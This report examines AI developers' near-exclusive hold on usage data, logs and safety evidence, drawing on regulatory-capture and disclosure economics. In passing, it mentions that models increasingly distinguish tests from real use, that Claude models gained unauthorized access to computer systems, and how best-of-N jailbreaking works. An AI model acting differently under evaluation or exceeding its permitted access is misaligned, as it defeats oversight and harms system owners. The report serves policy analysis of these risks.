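# AI developers' exclusive control of usage data and evidence about how deployed models behave

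## What AI developers can see that others cannot

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude normally run on computers that the company behind them owns or rents, so every question a user types and every answer they receive goes through those machines. The company that trains a model and usually runs it for others (the developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) therefore builds up a record of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which hardly anyone else has. Users see their own conversations. Researchers and journalists have published reports, their own experiments and whatever conversations people share with them. The claim at issue is that developers have near-exclusive control of the evidence about their own products and mostly decide how much of it anyone else gets.

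OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its DevDay 2026 recap on September 29, 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review advised by experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, had estimated that the leading AI systems together had at least 700 million weekly users. If a harmful kind of answer reached one in 10,000 OpenAI users in a given week, 120,000 people would receive it. Each would see one bad answer and have no way to tell whether it was a fluke or part of a pattern.

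Outsiders can see more of what happens on social media than in chatbot conversations. Anyone can read a public post, count others like it and trace who shared it, even if the platform doesn't disclose private messages or how its ranking system works. Unless the user shares a chatbot conversation, only the user, the developer and perhaps a business in between have copies. Some conversations become public by accident. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy in language models, mention more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that leaked through public links.

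### Four kinds of evidence

Telemetry is the automatic record of use other than the text itself, covering volume, timing, errors, ratings and accounts. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for much the same thing in the documentation for its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model), and includes usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Ten screenshots of a chatbot encouraging a delusion prove that it happens. Calculating its prevalence, meaning the share of users or conversations in which it happens, also requires the total number of users or conversations, which telemetry supplies.

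Conversation logs, which together with telemetry make up usage data, are the stored text of what users asked and what the model answered or did. Only logs can show, across all users, what people ask for and how the model responds over a long exchange. They also show patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Axios, in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), quotes a second example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. Either question alone could be innocent. Logs end with the conversation,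 so even developers usually cannot see whether the user followed the advice or what came of it.

In an internal evaluation, a developer tests its own model and holds the full results. Developers can test versions that are never released, or models with their safeguards switched off, so the results can show what a company knew when it released a model, which usage data cannot. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This weakens internal evaluations as evidence and makes usage data more valuable, because a developer can check a reassuring test result against what the model did after release.

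Incident records cover events in which a deployed or internally used model caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic refers to three incidents it reported on July 30, 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The owner of such a system will have some traces of the break-in, but only the developer, or whoever else was running the model, can establish what instructions the model had, what it did beforehand and whether it has done the same thing elsewhere.

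Many people use these models through an operator, a business that builds a product on a developer's model. The operator has its own records, separate from the developer's.

| Evidence | What the user has | What the operator has | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Their own use | Use of its own product | All traffic to its servers |
| Conversation logs | Their own chats | Its customers' chats | Whatever its terms let it keep |
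| Internal evaluations | Published summaries | Tests of its own product, plus published summaries | Full results for its own models |
| Incident records | What happened to them | Cases in its own product | Cases that it detects or that others report to it |

### One request and its copies

An insurer might offer its customers a claims assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. When a customer describes a burst pipe and asks whether the policy covers it, the insurer's software adds instructions, probably with the text of the policy, and sends it all through the API. The customer sees only the question and the answer, while the insurer has the full exchange, the customer's name and the outcome of the claim. It keeps these records for as long as its own rules and the law allow.

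On its side, OpenAI may store two kinds of record. Its "abuse monitoring logs" can contain the prompt, the response and the output of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. "Application state" is the data a feature has to save to work. Depending on the feature, this data may disappear within minutes or stay until the insurer deletes it. If the assistant also calls an outside service, for example to look up the weather on the night of the leak, that service receives data too and follows its own retention policy.

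Anthropic also normally deletes API traffic within 30 days, but *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists exceptions. When its classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, it keeps the associated data for five years. After a year, then, much of the remaining text comes from chats that classifiers flagged or users rated. A harmful answer that no classifier flagged and no user rated may well be unavailable even to Anthropic.

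When people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, with no operator in between, the developer holds their account as well as the text of their chats. OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already de-identified (OpenAI, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). It can keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days and lets eligible enterprise customers retrieve such chats during that time, so an employer may be able to read chats an employee expected to disappear. Anthropic also clears deleted consumer chats within 30 days, but if the user lets it train on their conversations, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years (Anthropic, *How long do you store my data?*). On its enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit.

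Such figures go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Mireshghallah and Li reported that Google kept conversations with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, and kept those that human reviewers had examined for three years, even if the user deleted their activity. They also reported that Anthropic kept rated conversations for up to ten years, twice the period in its present policy.

A developer also may not have read the logs it holds. Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read conversations in the business data it now retains from its most capable models. A small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Much of what a developer knows about its traffic must therefore come from software that counts and classifies it, and that software can find only what people have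 designed it to detect.

### Where the developer's view stops

Each AI developer's monopoly on usage data covers only its own models. Nobody can study ChatGPT's logs at scale without OpenAI's cooperation, unless a court or a law requires access. But OpenAI does not have Claude's logs and Anthropic does not have Gemini's, so a user turned away by one service can continue on another without either company seeing all of the user's requests.

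Zero-retention contracts further limit what developers can see, because the developer agrees not to keep the text of a business customer's requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes terms under which the company does not retain prompts or responses after it has processed a request, and its staff cannot review them. The exception is images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI is legally required to report. With such a contract, the insurer in the example would hold the only full log of its customer's question. The terms cover only content, so OpenAI can still count requests, bill for them and record which account sent them.

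In 2026 the two companies took different approaches to these contracts. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its new Fable and Mythos models, even for customers who previously had none. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests." In August OpenAI responded with Private Safety Processing, which uses automated systems to scan for misuse across a customer's related requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert.

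Anthropic then made a similar change, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Businesses can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic sends any flags straight to them without its own staff having to review anything. The system launched on November 23 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), a Russian-language account based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that customers must still keep the data for 30 days and that Anthropic's software scans it every 15 minutes for signs of cyberattack. Anthropic learns that there may be a threat but cannot read the requests behind it.

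Some operators now have logs that the developer will never see. This weakens the claim of exclusive control considerably for business traffic, but very little for the general public. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to people on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Unlike a bank, someone who tells ChatGPT about an illness or a failing marriage generally cannot keep those prompts from the developer. Such conversations matter most for questions about a chatbot's effect on its users.

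The developers also still set the terms. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a model from zero retention for particular customers, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic still retains Fable and Mythos data for 30 days by default. Its *Covered Models* describes the zero-retention option for eligible Fable customers as a temporary bridge to the new system, and the company may change or withdraw that option. Logs held by a customer such as a bank are also no easier for researchers to obtain. Someone who wanted to study how Claude behaves inside large companies would now have to ask many firms instead of one.

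The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, because the trained parameters are published and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer receives no requests, telemetry or logs. A hosting company that runs the model for paying customers can keep records, but if someone runs it on a machine at home, there may be none. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as hard as they like, including with its safeguards removed, without anyone's permission. But publishing the parameters does not make it easier for them or anyone else to find out what the model's users are doing with it.

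### What policymakers have to work with

Economists speak of an information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others do not. A government deciding whether to regulate a chatbot has this disadvantage relative to the chatbot's developer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so acting early can lock in rules that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. They frame this as a problem of timing, and part of it would remain even if every company disclosed its data now, because some harms take years to appear and some evidence does not exist yet.

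According to the same report, the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. That is roughly what one would expect when cases come to light one at a time and companies hold the usage totals needed to calculate rates, although much of this misuse happens where no AI developer could observe it either. The report's evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary.

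Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers hold most of the data, logs and model access needed to evaluate an AI system. As a result, they say, developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. They warn that oversight bodies without a sound design are open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. These researchers all work on independent evaluation of AI and so have a stake in wider access, but their account of who holds what is consistent with the companies' own retention policies.

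They add that operators, the businesses that deploy a model, are often the only ones who could test it in the setting where it is used, with real customers and consequences, but they rarely have the information from the developer that such a test requires. The insurer may have every word its assistant has written and still not know what OpenAI found when it tested the underlying model.

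## How regulators come to depend on information from industry

Regulators depended on industry for information long before AI. An agency that limits factory emissions needs to know what a process emits and what a cleaner one would cost, and one that approves new drugs needs to know how patients did in trials. The company being regulated usually has the best information, but it also has a stake in what the agency concludes. Economists and lawyers have studied this dependence for decades and still disagree about how much damage it does.

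The best-known theory treats information as only one of industry's advantages. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the Chicago research center named after Stigler, traces the reasoning to Mancur Olson's work on collective action: a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $2 each per year and brings four companies a combined $20 million. Hardly any customers will read the rule, let alone lobby against it, but the companies will hire people to defend it.

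This became known as capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the theory, the first being that Stigler overclaims. The theory also explains little about what happens inside an agency, where officials know some things about a company and have to decide what to pass on.

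### Why a company gains when its regulator stays silent

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) models regulation with three parties: a firm, the agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the terms but relies on the agency for information.

The firm is a monopoly that produces a quantity q at a total cost of C = (β − e)q, where β is the unit cost its technology would give it without effort from its managers, and e is how much their effort lowers that cost. Effort costs the managers ψ(e), which rises faster and faster as e grows. The technology is either efficient (low β) or inefficient (high β), and only the firm knows which. Congress sees the total cost and the output but neither β nor e, so it cannot tell whether the firm has efficient technology and managers who make little effort, or inefficient technology and managers who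 make more.

A made-up example shows how much a firm can gain from this ignorance. Suppose the base cost is $12 a unit in an old plant and $10 in a modern one, and cutting it by e dollars takes effort that costs the managers e²/2 million dollars. Congress wants even an old plant to get down to $8, which requires a $4 cut, so it pays $8 million to cover that effort. A firm with a modern plant can pass it off as an old one, reach $8 with a $2 cut that costs its managers $2 million, and keep the other $6 million. In general, the firm keeps Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ), where ψ is the cost of effort, e is the effort Congress asks of an inefficient firm, and Δβ is the difference in base cost between the two technologies. Economists call this extra profit an information rent.

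The agency has the staff and expertise to investigate, and it discovers β with probability p. Laffont and Tirole suggest thinking of p as set by the agency's budget for investigation. They also assume that the agency's evidence is hard, meaning that it can prove what it found but cannot invent a finding. The agency can therefore mislead Congress only by claiming to have found nothing when it did discover β. Congress cannot detect this lie, because the agency sometimes does find nothing.

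A firm with an old plant earns no rent whatever the agency reports, so it gains nothing from the agency's silence. A firm with a modern plant, about which the agency does have something to report, keeps its $6 million rent if the agency stays silent and loses it if the agency reports the truth.

In the model, such a firm would pay the agency to stay silent. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are possible but uncommon, and they put more weight on the hope of a later job in the industry, personal relationships and a company's willingness not to criticize the agency in public. Because such favors are indirect or risky, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. If λ is 0.5, a firm protecting $6 million can offer the agency benefits worth up to $4 million. To get an honest report, Congress has to pay the agency at least that much more for reporting than for staying silent.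 In symbols, s₁ − s* ≥ Φ(e)/(1 + λ), where s₁ is the agency's income when it reports an efficient firm, s* is its basic income and Φ(e) is the amount the firm is protecting.

Rewarding the agency is expensive, so Congress also reduces the rent that a modern plant earns by passing as an old one. If Congress asks an old plant to get its cost down only to $9, that rent falls from $6 million to $4 million, and the reward the agency needs falls to about $2.7 million. Under the best contract available to Congress, nobody pays a bribe, so an investigator would find no corruption. The public is still worse off, because the inefficient firm has less reason to cut its costs and its price goes up. Even the efficient firm earns less than it would if it could not influence the agency.

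In this model, outside groups influence policy only by getting the agency to hide information from Congress, so only groups that benefit from an uninformed Congress have power. These can include residents who live with the plant's pollution, because an uninformed Congress settles for less output. Customers want high output and low prices, which require an informed Congress, so they have no influence however well they organize. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agency is the only source of information. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that consumer groups could make the public better off by gathering their own information and monitoring the agency.

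Later economists modeled capture without bribery. In models of "soft capture", the agency has to spend money to investigate, and the firm offers it a less accurate estimate for free. If the agency passes that estimate on, it avoids the work of investigating and still has something to show the legislature, while the firm keeps more of its economic rent. Both are better off, so they need no secret deal. Because neither has to be corrupt, this seems a more plausible description of an overworked agency than bribery does.

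### How agencies get companies to talk

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) opens with *United States v. Morton Salt*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision that describes an agency's power to get information from the people best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so." An agency with that power can demand records, but it first has to know that they exist.

An agency can also take advantage of an industry's difficulty in keeping secrets. No industry wants to hand over information that will lead to costly rules. But the agency may need only one company to talk, because a company cannot take back what it has disclosed and the government can use it to regulate the whole sector. An industry with a shared secret therefore has to keep every member quiet. Coglianese and colleagues call this a collective action problem, the same kind that Stigler thought consumers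 faced.

Other companies can be expected to punish one that reveals a hazard to regulators, so these conversations work best informally and out of public view. Coglianese and colleagues argue that such contacts can help the government, and that complete transparency would deprive it of valuable information. Critics have long treated the same contacts as a warning sign of regulatory capture. Outsiders cannot tell a private meeting in which a company reveals a hazard from one in which it talks the agency out of a rule.

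### When companies supply too much

An agency can also have more information than it can handle. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) uses "information capture" to describe how companies and other parties can gain control of a regulatory decision by communicating far more than their message requires. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how much anyone may file, which Wagner calls "filter failure." Appeals courts cap the length of briefs, but a company dealing with an agency can send letters, request meetings, submit volumes of technical comments and petition for changes after the rule is final. Staff have to work through all of it, knowing that the agency may be sued over a point they miss.

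Officials who are determined to resist industry can still come to depend on its information, because nobody has to win them over for this to happen. The company may not even intend it. Public interest groups that might have challenged an engineering claim drop out when they run out of time, money or expertise, leaving the agency with a file that comes almost entirely from industry. Wagner counts secrecy as another way of making it harder to find things out, so a critic can end up equally uninformed whether a company publishes nothing or buries the important page among thousands of others.

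Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for this imbalance in 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industries such as boat manufacturing and coke ovens. For each rule, law students coded the EPA's index of documents, which logs letters, calls and meetings. They then coded the agency's own account of the significant comments and what it changed in response. The researchers chose the EPA partly because of its reputation for resisting gifts, revolving-door jobs and other traditional forms of capture.

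Before publishing a proposed rule, the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Its formal information requests produced another 86 written exchanges with industry. This stage lasted about four years on average, so the agency could settle a great deal before the public had a text to comment on. In earlier interviews about EPA rules, a company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document containing a draft regulation and technical data, which the company submitted before the agency had really begun its own process.

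The formal comment period was only slightly less lopsided. Industry filed 81% of the comments, about 35 per rule. Public interest groups filed 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The EPA made an average of 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83% weakened the rule. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

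These figures are much better evidence about access than about results. The coders could not distinguish large changes from small ones. They assumed that weakening changes came from industry, and on some measures their agreement with one another was poor. Companies that have to comply with a rule will also make most of the complaints about a strict first draft. Public interest groups were more involved than the contact figures suggest, since the EPA issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, which the researchers attribute mostly or entirely to lawsuits by such groups.

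*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) examined five of the costliest early rules, and its estimates suggest important cuts in toxic emissions from printing and paper plants. But Wagner and colleagues report that environmental groups won five of the six cases that had reached judgment, so in those rules the EPA had probably given industry more than the law allowed. Such corrections were rare, because courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

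### An airliner and twelve antidepressants

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received too little information when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It did so before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

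The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. Its final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the result of the session.

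In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The group believed that MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, operated only in a narrow range of high-speed conditions, and the two pilots did not tell it that Boeing had extended the software to much lower speeds. The group left MCAS out of its report, so airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change, so part of the problem was that the agency did not share the information internally. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

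The FAA had the authority to refuse to certify the plane until it saw every simulator result, but nobody at the agency could ask about a session they didn't know had happened.

Drug regulation deals with that problem better. A company seeking US approval for a drug has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials it will use to support its application and how it plans to analyze them, and then submit the results. The FDA therefore has a list of trials that includes the disappointing ones. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the medical journals for each trial.

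| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported positive results, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published trials also made the drugs' benefit look 32% larger overall, and between 11% and 69% larger for individual drugs. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not establish whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

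The doctor could not have discovered this by reading carefully, since most of the published papers accurately reported their own trials. Discovering it required a complete list of trials, which existed because the government had made companies supply it. The FDA had held these results for years while doctors went on relying on the journals to prescribe. Everyone else learned what the results showed only after outside researchers obtained the FDA's reviews and compared them with the published papers.

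### How much of this is capture?

Regulators may depend on information from industry less than people usually claim. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, often on thin evidence. Its example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it proves only that one lawyer with an interest in the matter expected them to.

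Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges regulatory capture should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but the regulation still does more good than harm. They expect weak capture to be common and object to treating it as a reason for deregulation.

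None of the three cases is a clear example by that standard. The air-toxics study documents plenty of industry action but doesn't measure how far the rules moved from the public interest. Boeing admitted to deceiving the FAA, but a company that has to deceive an agency may not have captured it. The antidepressant study concerns what doctors read and doesn't claim that the FDA favored anyone. Wagner's information capture can occur without anyone intending it, so some of it would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition. This seems to be a limitation of their definition, since a rule based on one-sided information can be bad whatever the companies intended. Carpenter and Moss are also unimpressed by formal models of the kind Laffont and Tirole developed. They note that Laffont and Tirole's later book offers no empirical test and has limited application to the forms of capture that matter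 most for policy.

Dependence on industry can also serve the public. Wagner and colleagues quote an EPA official who said the agency brings companies in early because otherwise it would write ridiculous rules from textbooks, without understanding "what the hell we are regulating." An emissions limit that no existing equipment can meet protects nobody if a court strikes it down. Dependence becomes a problem when the agency cannot independently check what companies tell it, or when nobody else involved knows enough to object.

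### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to AI developers. Officials who refused to consult them would write worse rules. When a developer or its reviewer reports no sign of some harm, outsiders cannot tell whether it searched thoroughly, searched poorly, or chose to say nothing. The silent agency's report to Congress was ambiguous in the same way. Wagner's problem could also arise. If a developer gave ten million conversation logs to a small agency that lacked the software or staff to analyze them, the developer would satisfy a demand for transparency, but the agency would learn very little.

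The tactic of finding one company willing to talk works only partly in AI regulation. A rival developer can tell a regulator how easy it is to detect a kind of misuse, or what a safeguard costs, but it cannot report how often ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusion last month because it does not have OpenAI's logs.

Most people outside government cannot require AI developers to share evidence about how their models behave. The EPA could send formal requests to factories, and the FDA could make approval depend on seeing the trial results. Even the outnumbered environmental groups could read the EPA's files, comment on a proposal and sue over a missed deadline. Courts and some recent laws can force AI developers to hand over certain records, but a parent, journalist or researcher who suspects that a chatbot is harming people usually has no right to the logs or test results that would settle the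 matter. They can ask the developer, which can refuse or choose which figures to release.

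## Why a company can gain by choosing what to disclose

One would expect a company to release the flattering figures if it can choose. Economists call it selective disclosure when a company releases true information but withholds other true information that would change the conclusion. In 1981, two economists showed that this should fail completely if outsiders can check whatever the company tells them and know that it has the information. Outsiders will then treat silence as bad news, so the company will do best to reveal everything. Much of the later theory looked for conditions under which this result does not hold.

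### The unraveling result

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples. They know the seller has counted the apples, and the seller cannot lie, because anyone can count them afterward. If the label reads "at least six apples," buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They assume a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number.

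The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose that products score anywhere from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe), that every score is equally likely, and that each company wants outsiders to rate its product as highly as possible. If every company stays silent, outsiders assume the average, 0.5, so any company that scores above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones average 0.25, so a company that scores 0.3 or 0.4 gains by publishing too. The average among silent companies then drops to 0.125, and keeps dropping until every company that scores above 0 gains by publishing. Economists call this process unraveling.

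Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to report to a buyer or regulator. In the proof, a company never accepts a rating below its true score, because it can always publish that score. Outsiders who understand the company's strategy are right on average, so the average rating must equal the average true score. Since no rating is below the true score, every company's rating must equal its true score.

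This result suggests that developers' control over their data may not be a problem. Grossman considered only truthful statements so that he could see what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying, and in his model it adds nothing. The result also doesn't depend on competition, which matters here because no rival can report what is in a developer's logs.

The conditions are hard to meet, though. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know," which someone outside an AI company usually can't do.

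### When outsiders do not know whether the company has looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their company's future earnings. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the explanation that became a standard model. Managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never measured anything.

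Suppose that each company has measured its product's safety with probability p, and that outsiders know p but not which companies have measured. A company can stay silent but cannot lie. It will publish its score only if the score is higher than the rating outsiders give to silent companies, so it hides any score below some cutoff x.

Two groups are silent. A share 1 − p of companies have not measured, and their products average 0.5. A share p·x have measured and found a score below x, and their products average x/2. Outsiders cannot separate the groups, so they give every silent company the combined average:

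[(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

A company that scores exactly x does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives p·x² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0.

If p is 0.75, x is 1/3. A quarter of companies are silent because they have not measured, and another quarter because they are hiding a score below 1/3, so half of the silent companies are hiding a bad result. A company that hides a score of 0.05 gets a rating of 0.33, nearly seven times its actual score.

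| Chance that a company has measured (p) | It hides scores below (x) | Companies that stay silent | Silences that conceal a bad result | Companies hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | None | 0% |

A small chance that a company hasn't measured lets a much larger share of companies hide bad results. When 99% have measured, 10% stay silent, but only 1% are silent because they have no results to report. Concealment is most common when 75% have measured, so an industry that moves from 50% to 75% will hide more bad results, although it will also publish more good ones.

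These outsiders' estimates are right on average. With p at 0.75, products in the silent half average 1/3 and those in the published half average 2/3, so the overall average is the correct 0.5. Outsiders rate every silent company's product at 1/3, which helps the company with a bad result and hurts the one that never measured, whose product averages 0.5. The public can't tell a dangerous product from an untested one.

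A similar problem arises when a company has many results. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of a seller's N facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the k best and the buyer assumes that every missing result is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests and publishes the best five. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those five will average about 0.93, although all 40 average about 0.5. A reader who knows there were 40 tests can allow for this, but one who doesn't can't distinguish this company from one that ran only five tests and did well on all of them.

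### Costly disclosure and trusting readers

Companies can also withhold low scores when publishing has a cost, even if everyone knows they have measured. Smith traces this idea to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If publishing costs c on the same scale as the ratings, a company with a score at the cutoff x gets x − c by publishing and x/2, the average of all the scores below it, by staying silent. These are equal when x = 2c, so with a cost of 0.1, companies hide every score below 0.2, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

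Disclosing a figure may hurt a company because the figure is expensive to produce and verify, or because it helps competitors. Smith distinguishes news that discourages rivals, such as the company's own technical advance, from news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a product they could also sell. Companies have reason to withhold news that attracts rivals, even when it is good. A detailed breakdown of what people use a chatbot for would probably be news of this kind. Smith suggests that expense or help to competitors is the more likely explanation for silence when a company plainly has the information, as when it redacts contracts that it has to file with the US securities regulator.

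Unraveling also requires outsiders to assume the worst about silence, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which senders decided whether to share private information with receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

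A change to the safety example shows how a company can gain from such trust. Suppose every company has measured and everyone knows it, but only half of outsiders work out the true average score of the silent companies. The other half read nothing into silence and assume a score of 0.5. If companies care about their average rating, they will hide every score below 1/3. At that cutoff, the trusting half gives a silent company 0.5 and the skeptical half gives it 1/6, which average to 1/3. This is the same cutoff as when a quarter of companies had not measured.

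A simple game is weak evidence of how regulators behave, because they deal with companies' statements for a living, but it may be a better guide to the general public. The finding about feedback matters especially for chatbots, because people who wrongly assume that an unreported risk is small will rarely learn the true figure and so have little chance to become more skeptical.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

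A law requiring companies to disclose every risk they know of could stop them from hiding known risks, but a company can still comply while disclosing less if it avoids learning about risks in the first place.

In the example with p at 0.75, a company that measures has a one-third chance of getting a score it will hide, which earns it a rating of 1/3, and a two-thirds chance of getting a score it will publish, which averages 2/3. Its expected rating is about 0.56. A company that doesn't measure gets 1/3, so measuring raises the expected rating by about 0.22. If the law makes companies publish whatever they find, outsiders have no reason to suspect a silent company of hiding a low score, and they rate it 0.5. A company that measures can also expect 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing from measuring and still has to pay for the test.

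Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyze this for a firm that can pay k to learn the harm h that its product causes. Its profit π(h) falls as the harm rises. Under mandatory disclosure, learning h is worth E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), the average profit when the firm knows the harm minus its profit when everyone assumes the average harm. Unlike in the simpler example, this is more than zero, because a firm that knows h can adjust its price. But it is always less than under voluntary disclosure, where the firm can hide a bad result and where not testing also counts against it. Fewer firms therefore test under mandatory disclosure, and their incentive to test usually falls short of the benefit to society because they cannot charge customers for the full benefit they get from the information. If demand is linear, the firm captures exactly half of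 the benefit to society.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers the bad news that firms already have, and consumers no longer distrust firms that simply have not tested. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, but consumers see the extra results only when they are good. Those results help people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided, but do little for anyone mainly worried about harm.

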